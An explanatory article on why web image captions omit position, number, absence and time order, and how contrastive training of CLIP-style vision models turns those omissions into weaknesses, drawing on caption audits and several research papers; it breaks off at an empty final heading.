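# What image captions leave out, and what vision models trained on them fail to learn

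## How a vision model learns from captions

A caption-trained vision model is a neural network that learns to recognise what images show from the text people have attached to them. Most of that text comes from the web, where page authors give images a short description, called alt text, for readers who cannot see them. The best-known such model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Developers use CLIP and its successors to sort and search images, and build the same kind of network into many chatbots that answer questions about photographs.

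Captions leave out most of what an image shows. Someone who posts a photograph of two dogs on a grey sofa may write "lazy Sunday", and even a careful writer is unlikely to mention that there is no cat, that the sofa has five cushions, or that the smaller dog is to the left of the larger one. CLIP and similar models are weak on much the same details: absence, exact number, position, and which property belongs to which object. To judge whether the omissions cause these weaknesses, we need to know how the models are trained.

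### Why captions replaced labels

Before CLIP, computer vision relied mostly on labels. Annotators assigned each image to one category from a fixed list, and a network learned to predict the category. ImageNet, the standard collection, supplied 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A network trained this way has no output for anything outside the list, and adding a concept requires collecting more labelled images.

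Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, argued for training on text instead of a fixed list of labels. Sentences can name far more things than a list can, and the web already holds huge numbers of them, so nobody has to pay annotators to write them. Labels also leave things out. ImageNet has a single label for all traffic and street signs, and the team suspected that this encourages a network to discard the differences between signs. Simple classifiers built on CLIP's features beat those built on the best ImageNet-trained network by 14.7 percentage points at recognising German traffic signs. The explanation is a guess, but the same idea applies to captions, since training does little to make a network keep a distinction that the captions never mark.

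The team needed more captions than any existing collection offered. The carefully annotated sets held about 100,000 photographs each, and a public set of 100 million photographs shrank to 15 million after the team removed images whose "titles" were camera file names or similar text. So they gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries, a list that started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. This method spreads the data over many words but doesn't make individual captions more complete.

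### The contrastive loss

Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to produce each caption word by word. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a network that predicted only which words the caption contained, regardless of order. Efficiency improved another fourfold when the network only had to match images with their captions. They chose matching because the network learned to name objects fastest that way.

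CLIP is a dual encoder, with one network for images and one for text. Their outputs are combined only in a similarity score. Each training step uses a batch of *N* = 32,768 image-caption pairs. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, or list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for each caption. A learned linear map brings both kinds of vector to the same size, and each vector is then scaled to length 1. These scaled vectors are the embeddings, *x*ᵢ for image *i* and *y*ᵢ for its caption. Their dot product *x*ᵢ · *y*ᵢ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing every image with every caption gives a table of about a billion similarities, of which only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to true pairs.

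Training raises the true pairs' similarities relative to the rest. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the quantity that it minimises, which in the notation used here is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)
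$$

In the left-hand fraction, the image stays fixed and the denominator sums over all captions in the batch, so the fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image *i*. The right-hand fraction fixes the caption and sums over the images. The factor of one half averages the two directions, so the loss is symmetric. If the model gave every true pair a probability of 1, each logarithm would be 0 and so would the loss. A model that scored all pairs as equally similar would give each true pair a probability of 1/32,768, for a loss of about 10.4.

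The number *t*, the inverse of the temperature, sets how sharply the model separates similar scores. The model learns *t* along with its other parameters. CLIP's developers started the temperature at 0.07, which makes *t* about 14, and capped *t* at 100 because training became unstable beyond that. At the cap, a caption whose cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 150 times the probability, and one that is 0.01 higher gets less than three times. Small differences in similarity can therefore decide a match, but captions with equal similarity get equal probability whatever the value of *t*.

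The loss depends only on whether the right caption scores above the other captions in the batch, not on how well it describes the image. Zhai and colleagues point out that the method assumes the other captions are unrelated to the image, which is often untrue. If a batch contains two beach photographs, each one's caption counts as wrong for the other. Suppose an image shows three dogs in a park and its caption reads "dogs in the park". Dogs and a park are usually enough to pick out the image's caption among 32,768, so the model gains nothing from counting the dogs and little from learning the order of the words.

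Zhai and colleagues proposed a variant, SigLIP, that drops the comparison across the batch and treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question about whether that image and caption belong together. It works better than the original loss in batches below about 16,000 pairs and about equally well in large ones. Many newer systems take their image encoder from the SigLIP family. The encoder still learns from images and whatever somebody wrote beside them.

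### Classifying an image with sentences

Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories that nobody labelled for it. The user writes one sentence per category, such as "A photo of a crane.", and the text encoder embeds each sentence. The model then embeds the image and picks the sentence whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no example images. Radford and colleagues report 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a well-known network trained on all 1.28 million labelled images. The best earlier zero-shot result was 11.5%.

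The wording of the candidate captions affects the model's accuracy. "Crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and single words are rare among the training captions, so the template "A photo of a {label}." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the category name alone. Averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5 points. The model always picks one of the captions it is given, even if none of them is true of the image.

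When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, they reported that the zero-shot model was weak at counting objects in synthetic scenes and could be close to random at judging the distance to the nearest car.

### Chance level and linear probes

A score on a multiple-choice test is "close to random" when it is near the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing. If a test offers *k* answers and each is right equally often, the chance level is 1/*k*. An accuracy of 50% is therefore no better than guessing when the model chooses between two captions, but quite good when it chooses among eight colours. Guessing can also score noticeably above or below chance on a small test. On 200 two-option questions, it will usually score between 43% and 57%. A score well below chance shows that the model systematically favours wrong answers.

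When a model fails a zero-shot test, the image embedding may lack the information, or it may hold the information in a form that comparison with the sentence doesn't detect. Researchers distinguish these cases with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, compute embeddings for a set of labelled images, and train a linear classifier (a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers for each possible answer) to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new images, the embedding held the information. Radford and colleagues preferred probes to retraining the whole network because probes are more limited. Retraining can hide a failure by teaching the network what it hadn't learned before.

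The probe can be compared unusually directly with zero-shot classification, because both are linear classifiers on the same image embeddings. The probe learns its weights from labelled examples, while the zero-shot classifier uses sentence embeddings as its weights. On ImageNet, CLIP's accuracy was 76.2% with zero-shot classification and 85.4% with the probe. On most datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 points lower than the probe's.

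*CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) gives an example of a carefully designed probe. Each synthetic scene contains two objects, and a separate probe for each object predicts its colour from eight options, so chance accuracy is one in eight. Each pairing of colour and object appears in either the probe's training images or its test images, never both, so the probe cannot succeed by memorising pairings. Even so, a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, and a probe can fail even when the information is present, if no weighted sum can extract it.

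### Models that answer in text

CLIP produces only scores. A generative vision-language model is a language model that also takes an image as input and produces text, so a tester can ask it how many dogs are in the image. Most of these models reuse an image encoder that learned from captions.

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced a simple design, LLaVA. CLIP's image encoder, which was itself trained on captions, processes the picture. A trainable matrix then converts the resulting features into vectors the same size as the language model's word vectors, and the language model reads these along with the user's question. The features come from separate patches of the image, so they give the language model more information than the single vector that CLIP compares with sentences. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), training has two stages. The first uses captions again, training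 the matrix on image-caption pairs while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. In the second, the language model learns to follow instructions about images.

The recipe is still in use. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used it to build 210 models, joining each of 70 encoders to each of three small language models, because the encoder determines what visual information reaches the language model. Larger systems use variations of the recipe. Qwen3-VL, for example, starts from a released SigLIP 2 encoder and trains it further (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Encoders trained without text are also available, but *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) found that one of them, DINOv3, learned slowly once attached to a language model, and concluded that efficient training still requires an encoder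 already aligned with language.

Some recent models have no separate encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a separate encoder for every size of Google's Gemma 4 except the 12-billion-parameter version. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) names that version and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight models to take in text, audio and images without separate encoders. In the Gemma model, the image patches pass through a single linear map.

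Ge, Li and Qiu (2026), in *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, tested what a model loses without a visual encoder. They trained the same small language model with and without a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, then scored each version's text predictions with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a plain grey image. On shuffled images, the two versions did about equally well for five of six image types. The encoder helped the model use the arrangement of the image, especially to read text. On digits that appear in documents, providing the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only two or three points without it. Public encoder-free models, including Gemma 4 12B, do learn to use arrangement, so the gap is not permanent.

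A more important measurement for judging a caption-trained model is how much its loss rises when the image is replaced with plain grey. For the encoder-free version, that rise never exceeded 0.11 on document images, even as the loss fell from 2.35 to 1.52 over training. The model got better at predicting the text mostly by learning how such texts tend to go, and it hardly used the images.

### Reporting bias, and the question it raises

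Researchers knew before CLIP was trained that text is a distorted record of the world. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme examined programs that collect general knowledge from text on the assumption that whatever writers mention often is common. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time", and plane crashes appeared about twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although motorcycles crash several hundred times as often per mile.

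The two researchers called this discrepancy reporting bias. How often something appears in text doesn't match how often it occurs in the world, because writers skip what readers already know and dwell on what interests them. The size of the gap depends on how one counts. When the researchers replaced raw phrase counts with a program that extracts general claims, breathing came out ahead of murder, at least partly because the program discarded mentions of murder that didn't include a victim. Readers can also sometimes infer what a text leaves out. For example, "Both my legs hurt" doesn't state that people have two legs, but a reader can work it out.

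A person is more likely to caption a photograph "at the game today!" than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that, as a result, captions rarely teach models counting, spatial relations, negation or the order of events.

What holds for a program that only reads text may not hold for CLIP, which also receives the picture. All 37 people are in it, and the image encoder might pick up their number without help from the caption. However, an incidental finding by Radford and colleagues suggests that exposure to images alone teaches little. One of their tests was to identify the country where a photograph was taken, and 21.5% of the test images had near-copies in CLIP's training data. This overlap raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. The team found that many of the copies' captions did not mention the place,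 which may be why.

A model that learns about images only from their captions may fail in two ways on things the captions leave out. It may not register them in the image at all, or it may register them but be unable to link them to the right word, because too few captions use that word for images that show them. Both failures produce the same wrong answer in a zero-shot test, but they need different fixes.

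## Predicting and counting what captions leave out

People omit things from captions for regular reasons, so we can often predict what a set of captions lacks before reading them. These reasons belong to pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Researchers have tested several predictions from pragmatics by comparing captions with the images they describe or by searching the training data.

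### Why a caption writer leaves things unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that speakers cooperate with their listeners by following unspoken rules, which he called maxims. The maxim of Quantity is to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Quality is to say only what you believe and have evidence for, Relevance is to keep to the point, and Manner is to be clear. Listeners assume that speakers follow these rules, so they think an unnecessary detail was mentioned for a reason and can be misled by it.

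How much information is enough depends on the question the speaker is answering, spoken or implied, which linguists call the question under discussion. If the question is "Where is the cat?", the cat's position is worth stating. Most captions answer nothing more specific than "What is this a picture of?", and the writer may have little idea who will read them. From these ideas, Kamath and colleagues predict that captions will contain little of four kinds of information.

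**Position.** People captioning a photograph of a cat to the left of a dog will tend to write "a cat and a dog". "A cat left of a dog" gives more detail than anyone asked for and suggests that the arrangement matters. "Left" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the viewer's left or the dog's. The linguist Leonard Talmy observed that when people describe a location, they place one thing, the figure, relative to another, the ground. The figure is usually smaller or more movable, so "a poster above a bed" sounds natural and "a bed under a poster" doesn't. A cat and a dog are about equally movable, so the writer has even less reason to locate one by the other.

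**Number.** Someone who photographs six cats is likely to write "a group of cats". Counting them takes effort, and few readers care whether there were six or seven.

Captions rarely mention what is absent from an image. Someone describing a picture of a dog and a cat wouldn't write "there are no parrots", because countless similar sentences would be just as true. Kamath and colleagues also cite psychological research suggesting that people process negative sentences more slowly than positive ones.

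Captions tend to leave out what happens before and after the moment pictured. If a photo shows a boy throwing a ball, the caption writer won't add that the ball will fall, because that is too obvious. When the outcome isn't obvious, a still photo gives the writer no evidence for it, so stating it would violate the maxim of Quality.

One weakness of this account is that almost any omission can be attributed to the maxim of Quantity after the fact. It is easier to test whether people report the missing information once they have a reason to, as the account says they should. If the owner has just adopted the cat in the photograph, the caption may well say where it is sitting. Kamath and colleagues tested this by giving annotators different instructions, and captions written without such prompting offer another test.

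### What people mention and what they skip

Measuring what a caption omits requires a separate record of what is in the image. Ferraro, Mostafazadeh and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research*, used 500 Flickr photographs on which annotators had marked almost everything visible, with 100,000 labels in all. An average image contained 8.04 top-level objects (whole objects rather than their parts or properties), and an average caption named 2.7 of them, about a third. The team called this a rough estimate. It relied on matching words in the caption to words in the labels, so an object named with an unusual synonym would count as omitted, even though several annotators had labelled each object.

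Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, made a similar comparison on COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday photographs. Each COCO image has five captions written by paid online workers and separate labels for the objects in it. Of 73 kinds of object, captions mentioned the most neglected one about half as often as it appeared. For many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized in the image. Captions also leave out properties, especially typical ones. For example, one caption described a scooter as yellow, while another didn't give the colour of some yellow bananas.

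Misra and colleagues then built a classifier that treats "present" and "mentioned" as separate variables. An ordinary classifier trained on captions learns one probability per word, the probability that a person would use that word for this image. Theirs splits this probability into two parts, both of which depend on the image:

$$
P(\text{mentioned}) = P(\text{mentioned}\mid\text{present})\,P(\text{present}) + P(\text{mentioned}\mid\text{absent})\,P(\text{absent})
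$$

Suppose the network is 95% sure that there is a bicycle in the background. People mention such bicycles 20% of the time and never mention absent ones, so the probability of a mention is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. An ordinary classifier would output 0.19, which a user would read as "probably no bicycle". The split version, which predicts presence and mention separately, can output 0.95 for presence and still match the captions.

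When a caption doesn't mention an object, it doesn't show whether the object was absent or the writer left it out. For the first half of training, the model was therefore trained as if everything mentioned was present and everything unmentioned was absent. In the second half, it learned how often people leave each thing out. Measured against COCO's labels for the 73 kinds of object, the score for detecting presence rose from 63.7 to 66.8 out of 100. A network trained on the object labels reached 76.3, so separating presence from mention closed about a quarter of the gap.

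Another of their experiments shows that what people omit depends partly on the image. The classifier predicted 1,000 common caption words. When it learned a single omission rate for each word, its score at predicting the captions rose only from 34.0 to 34.3, but when the rate could vary with the image, the score rose to 36.3. The model had learned, for instance, that people are more likely to mention a fence when it stands between a bear and a person than when it surrounds a football pitch.

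This method works only if some captions mention the thing. If no caption ever reports the absence of parrots, the method cannot estimate how often people leave that fact out.

#### When people do mention absence

If people use negation only when they have a reason to, their negations should concern things they expected to see. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott, 2016) gives the example of Queen Elizabeth, who was known for wearing dresses in public. "Queen Elizabeth isn't wearing a dress" would be a sensible thing to say if she appeared in jeans, but "Queen Elizabeth isn't wearing jeans" would be odd on an ordinary day.

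They searched Flickr30K, a set of about 159,000 crowd-written captions, for words such as "no", "not", "without" and "nobody", along with verbs such as "lack". They found 892 different sentences, or 0.56% of the captions, and the rate in COCO was almost the same, at 0.54%. They then read all 892 and sorted them by use. In 488, the writer noted that something was missing, as in "a man without a shirt playing tennis". Another 90 said that somebody was not doing something, and 26 referred to things outside the frame. In 71, the negation was part of a quotation or an idiom, such as a tattoo reading "no regrets".

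The missing things were often clothes. Shirtless people account for 282 of the sentences, almost a third, and people without shoes for another 59. The researchers expected that this would make it hard for a system to learn uses of negation unrelated to clothing. Writers also disagreed about when an absence was worth mentioning. In 86% of the Flickr30K images with any negation in their captions, only one of the five captions contained it.

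Negation is also rare in German and Dutch captions. van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017), in *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, compared captions of the same 1,014 images in English, German and Dutch, with 5,070 captions in each language. They found negation in 27 of the English captions, 20 of the German and 11 of the Dutch. They describe these rates as approximately equal, although the English rate is more than twice the Dutch. All three are below 0.6%. Only one image had captions with negation in all three languages. It showed a man with two prosthetic legs, whom writers described as having no legs.

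#### When people count

The prediction about number needs more qualification, because people who are asked to describe a picture count fairly often. Berger, Frermann and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Multilingual Study of Visual Constraints on Linguistic Selection of Descriptions*, analysed about three million captions in English, German, Chinese and Japanese. About 13% of the English captions and 34% of the Chinese ones contained a numeral other than one. By comparison, 0.46% of the English captions contained a negation.

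Caption writers stop counting when it takes effort. On COCO images, the use of numerals rose with the number of labelled objects up to four and then fell, while vaguer expressions such as "some" and "a few" kept rising. The pattern was the same in English, Chinese and Japanese. Four is also about the largest number of objects that people can recognise without counting. The match is approximate, because the object counts included all the labelled objects in an image, not just those of one kind. Still, it fits the explanation that writers avoid the effort of counting, and it suggests that captions contain many examples of "two" and "three" but few of "seven".

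Berger and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from an image alone whether its captions would contain a numeral or a negation. With an image encoder trained without any text, the classifiers were right 76% of the time for numerals and 63% for negation, where guessing would give 50%. An image's content therefore does more to determine whether people use a numeral than whether they use negation.

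### Searching the training data

Paid workers told to describe an image may report more than someone filling in alt text on a shop's website. To find out what models learn from, Kamath and colleagues examined four collections. LAION-2B contains about two billion images with their alt texts, and developers used it to train OpenCLIP, the open reproduction of CLIP. COCO is the crowd-written set described above. The other two are the complete training data of LLaVA-1.5, much of which the language model GPT-4 wrote, and of Molmo, an open model trained partly on descriptions that people spoke aloud.

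The audit had three steps, which can be repeated on any collection:

1. Search the text for a short list of words and record the percentage of entries that contain one. For position, the list was "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". For number it was "two" to "ten" and "2" to "10", for absence "not" and "n't", and for time "before" and "after".
2. Draw 100 of the hits for each kind of information in each collection, look at the images, and count how many hits really express that information about something visible. "Jeans under $25" doesn't count as position.
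3. Multiply the percentage from the first step by the share of genuine hits from the second.

For number in LAION, the search found a hit in 8.8% of captions, and the estimate after checking was 1.7%, so about 19 of every 100 hits were genuine. With a sample of 100, the true share of genuine hits could easily be anywhere from 12 to 28 in 100, which puts the final estimate between about 1.1% and 2.4% of captions.

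The table gives the results for all four collections. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of entries with a hit and the second is the estimated percentage with a genuine hit.

| Kind of information | LAION-2B | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 training data | Molmo training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3 / 0.1 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 5.8 / 4.7 | 3.3 / 2.2 |
| Number | 8.8 / 1.7 | 10.8 / 10.4 | 12.4 / 6.0 | 28.8 / 16.8 |
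| Absence | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 5.2 / 1.4 | 6.0 / 3.2 |
| Before/after | 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.1 | 1.7 / 0.6 | 2.9 / 0.3 |

Time order (before and after) is rare in every collection, at 0.6% or less. Absence is rare in LAION and COCO and reaches 3.2% at most. Position is rare in web text but not especially rare in COCO, and number is common everywhere except LAION. The pragmatic predictions therefore hold best for time and absence. How often captions mention number and position depends heavily on who wrote them and what the writers were asked to do. For example, Molmo's developers asked annotators to state how many objects there were.

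The gap between the two figures in a cell also differs between datasets. Almost every hit for position or number in COCO is genuine, because the writers were describing the picture in front of them, while most hits in LAION are not. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (2023), an earlier study that shares several researchers with the audit, describes a LAION caption about a bus or train coming "right behind you". The caption transcribed a joke printed on the image, which showed no bus or train.

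About half of the hits for number in LLaVA-1.5's data failed the check, and many of the failures across the data were false statements, such as "left of" where "right of" was correct. Kamath and colleagues attribute these errors to GPT-4's weakness at counting and spatial relations. A model can therefore learn number and position badly from text generated by a language model, even if that text mentions them more often than human captions do.

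### What a word search misses

Kamath and colleagues describe the share of hits as a loose upper bound on how often a relation occurs. This is true only for the words on their list. Checking the hits by hand removes false ones, but it doesn't find captions that express the same information in other words. The position list lacks "above", "behind", "next to" and "on". The researchers dropped "on" because phrases such as "on sale" and "on January 28" far outnumbered the spatial uses. They did sample the data for keywords they had missed, and they chose words that match the tests they later gave the models.

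For absence, we can estimate how much the audit's list misses. In Flickr30K, van Miltenburg and colleagues found "no" 371 times, "not" 198 times, "without" 141 times and "n't" 68 times. "Not" and "n't" make up only about 30% of all the negation words they found. The shortfall is similar in COCO, where the longer list gives 0.54% and the shorter one 0.2%. The audit's figures for absence may therefore be too low by a factor of about three for captions of this kind, but even tripled, they remain below 1% for both LAION and COCO.

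Other counts on LAION are similar in size. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that about 0.7% of captions in LAION-400M, a smaller version of the collection, contain negation terms, and that the negation is often unrelated to the image. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* found spatial prepositions in 0.2% of LAION-2B captions after removing non-spatial uses such as prices.

A larger limitation of word counts as a measure of reporting bias is that they show how often captions state something, but not how often they could have. A shop's photograph of a single shoe offers nothing to count and no second object to locate the shoe by. When Kamath and colleagues collected captions for 100 COCO images, most of the numbers people gave were "two", but they also found that few of the images showed more than two of anything. "Seven" is therefore rare in captions partly because of what people photograph.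 Comparisons like those of Ferraro and colleagues and Misra and colleagues avoid this problem because they start from a list of what is in the image. Anyone auditing a new collection should therefore also take a small sample of images, note what each one shows, and check how much of it the captions report.

### Whether rare information can still be learned

The 0.1% for position is still about two million of LAION's two billion captions, which is more than all the training images in ImageNet. Kamath and colleagues compare the 0.1% with the word "black", which occurs in 3.2% of LAION captions, so "black" is about 32 times as common. However, they didn't check the hits for "black" by hand. Unchecked hits for position make up 0.3% of captions, and if we use unchecked hits for both, "black" is about eleven times as common.

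The best evidence on how many examples a model needs comes from Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests and, for each one, counted the image-caption pairs in the training data where the caption contained the word and an image-tagging model found the thing in the image. They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models, trained on four collections of up to 400 million pairs, and of 24 image generators.

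Zero-shot accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency. If *f* is the number of matching pairs, the relation is

$$
\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f
$$

where *a* and *b* differ between models and tests. Every tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of points, *b*. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a bird species adds five points, adding five more takes 100,000 examples. Each further gain costs ten times as much data as the one before it.

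The researchers tested whether models score well on common concepts only because the training data contain near-copies of the test images. They removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Its accuracy fell substantially, but the straight line remained. The line also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a different mix of concepts.

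More than two thirds of the concepts appeared in an almost negligible share of each collection, and largely the same concepts were rare in every collection, however it was assembled. Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the worm snake and the tropical kingbird, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. The drop was smaller for the larger models.

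They also counted how many captions mention none of the concepts found in the image, as with the two dogs captioned "lazy Sunday". They called these pairs misaligned, and found that they made up 5% of LAION-400M and 36% of a collection drawn from Flickr. The test is lenient because one shared concept is enough to pass, so a caption that names three of eight objects counts as aligned.

We can't assume the line holds for position or absence, because the 4,029 concepts are mostly object names and scenes, with some actions, and none of the work concerns negation or spatial relations. The result is also a correlation, and rare species may be hard to tell apart for reasons other than rarity. If position words did behave like nouns, being 32 times rarer than "black" would lower performance on them by about one and a half steps of *b*. With two million examples, they would still be well represented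 by the standards of this study, and a model should handle them tolerably. But Kamath and colleagues found OpenCLIP models close to chance on position, so rarity alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

They suggest that some words are harder to learn from the same number of examples. Black shoes and a black horse are much the same colour, so an example of one helps with the other. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so learning the first teaches a model little about the second. This explanation is convincing for "before" but less so for "left of", which describes the same arrangement whatever the objects are. A model could in principle learn a single rule for "left of" from two million captions.

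## How missing words in captions become weaknesses in the model

CLIP models do worse on position than the number of position words in their training data would suggest, so part of the cause probably lies in how training uses the captions. The image encoder has no access to the caption, so it does best by giving most weight to whatever captions usually name. Even when a caption states a detail, the model can often pick out that caption without using the detail. Both effects make the model better at objects than at arrangements. Fuller captions give the image encoder more to learn from, but they can also make the right caption even easier to find by its words alone.

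### What the image encoder gives weight to

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the term information imbalance for data in which images show far more than their captions mention. A photograph of two dogs on a grey sofa might be captioned "lazy Sunday", "my dogs" or "two dogs on a sofa", and the image encoder has to produce one vector that lies close to whichever caption it turns out to be. This is harder than the text encoder's task, because most of what a caption mentions is also in the image. The paper argues that the image encoder therefore favours what captions are most likely to name, usually the main object.

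A made-up example illustrates the effect. Suppose each image shows one object in one colour, and captions name the object 90% of the time and the colour 20% of the time. Every object and every colour has its own direction in the embedding space, all at right angles, and a caption's vector is the sum of the directions it names. The image embedding has length 1, with weight *a* on its object and weight *b* on its colour. Its expected similarity to its caption is then

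$$
0.9\,a + 0.2\,b, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1
$$

This is largest when the weights are in proportion to the naming rates:

$$
a = \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2+0.2^2}} \approx 0.98, \qquad b = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.9^2+0.2^2}} \approx 0.22
$$

Two images of the same object in different colours now have a similarity of *a*², about 0.95, while two different objects of the same colour have a similarity of *b*², about 0.05. The embedding still contains the colour, but the colour hardly affects any comparison. The example simplifies real training by not scaling the captions to length 1 and by maximising the similarity of true pairs without pushing the wrong pairs apart.

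To measure this tilt in real models, Schrodi and colleagues compare how much a shared object and a shared attribute (a property such as "wet" or "red") each raise the similarity of two images:

$$
\text{MOAD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{s}_{\text{same object}} - \bar{s}_{\text{different object}}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{s}_{\text{same attribute}} - \bar{s}_{\text{different attribute}}\right)
$$

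Each *s̄* is an average cosine similarity between image embeddings. A positive score means the model favours objects, and a negative score means it favours attributes. The made-up example above would score about 0.45. Most of the 98 contrastive models they examined had positive scores, and models trained on large collections were less biased than those trained on smaller ones.

#### Why word counts don't explain the bias

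Schrodi and colleagues found that attribute words appear more often than object words in LAION-2B, so the number of object words in captions does not explain a model's bias towards objects. They concluded that the overall frequency of a word matters less than the probability that a caption names something when it is in the image. "Red" can be common across a whole collection because so many things are red, even if the caption of any particular red thing usually omits it. A bias towards things that captions are likely to name when present is a caption presence bias. Misra and colleagues estimated this probability, P(mentioned | present), which cannot be found by searching the captions for words.

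They tested the explanation on synthetic images of handwritten digits, controlling the colour, size, thickness, swelling and fractures. They trained five models, each with captions that always named one chosen factor and another picked at random. The chosen factor was different for each model. Each model favoured the factor that its captions always named. The bias was stronger in the image encoder than in the text encoder, as the argument predicts.

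In another set of runs, captions always named the digit but varied in how often they gave the attributes. When every word was equally common across the collection, MOAD was between 0.34 and 0.41, depending on the embedding size. When every caption named every factor, it fell to between 0.14 and 0.22. Differences in how often captions named each factor cannot explain the remaining bias, since every caption named them all. One possible reason is that there are ten digits but only two sizes, so the digit distinguishes images better than the size does.

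#### Less object bias doesn't mean better attribute recognition

In the digit experiments, adding attributes to the captions reduced the object bias and raised accuracy. But across the 98 existing models, Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's object bias and how well it recognised attributes, especially among models trained on large collections. Models that recognised objects better tended to recognise attributes better as well.

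MOAD is the difference between how well a model separates objects and how well it separates attributes, so it falls when the model gets better at attributes but also when it gets worse at objects. Whether a model recognises attributes therefore has to be tested directly, and even then a comparison with objects can mislead. On one test set, a standard CLIP model named the object correctly for 44.7% of images and the attribute for 18.7%, but the test counts only one adjective per image as correct, although several may be true of it.

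#### What happens to details that captions never state

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of the argument. In its model, an image reflects a set of factors such as shape, size and colour, while the text omits some of them and sometimes misstates others. Training pulls the embeddings of each image and its text together and otherwise spreads the embeddings out. If the text never gives the size, its embedding cannot depend on size, so neither can an image embedding that matches it. At the optimum, the embeddings contain no information about the omitted or misstated factors.

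The proof covers a simplified loss whose best solutions may differ from those of the real one. The result is also too strong to describe CLIP. Taken literally, it implies that occasional mistakes about colour in the captions would remove colour from the embeddings altogether, yet CLIP recognises colours reliably. The result is more informative about details that captions almost never state, such as what is absent from the image.

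### The modality gap

Information imbalance may also explain CLIP's modality gap, the separation of image embeddings and text embeddings into different regions of the embedding space. The gap is surprising because training raises the similarity between a photograph and its caption. But the image encoder can't predict what the caption will mention, which limits how similar the two can become. Once they reach that limit, the model can lower the loss further only by making wrong pairs less similar. Because the loss compares images only with captions, never with other images, this pushes the image and text embeddings apart.

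Schrodi and colleagues tested the explanation on real photographs by training three CLIP models on CC12M, a collection of about 12 million web images with captions. One model was trained on the full captions, another on half of each caption, and the third on a quarter. The gap was smaller when the captions were fuller. The models trained on full and half captions finished with almost the same loss, but the one with full captions was clearly better at retrieving the right caption. Models with similar training loss can therefore differ in how much they have learned. The researchers measured the gap in these runs but not object bias. The controlled evidence for object bias comes from the digit experiments.

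Earlier researchers had blamed the gap between the two encoders' outputs on the random starting weights, which place those outputs in different narrow cones. To rule this out, Schrodi and colleagues gave two encoders the same starting weights and trained them on pairs of images instead of images and text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap after training was 0.006 when the paired images were identical. It was 0.149 when one image was randomly cropped half of the time, so that it showed less than its partner.

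The size of the gap is a weak indicator of what a model can recognise. Across the 98 models, a larger gap went with slightly better performance, probably because model size and dataset size affect both. Among models trained on the same data, a larger gap more often went with worse performance, but few of these results were statistically significant. Removing the few embedding dimensions that cause most of the gap did not improve performance.

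### When the set of words is enough

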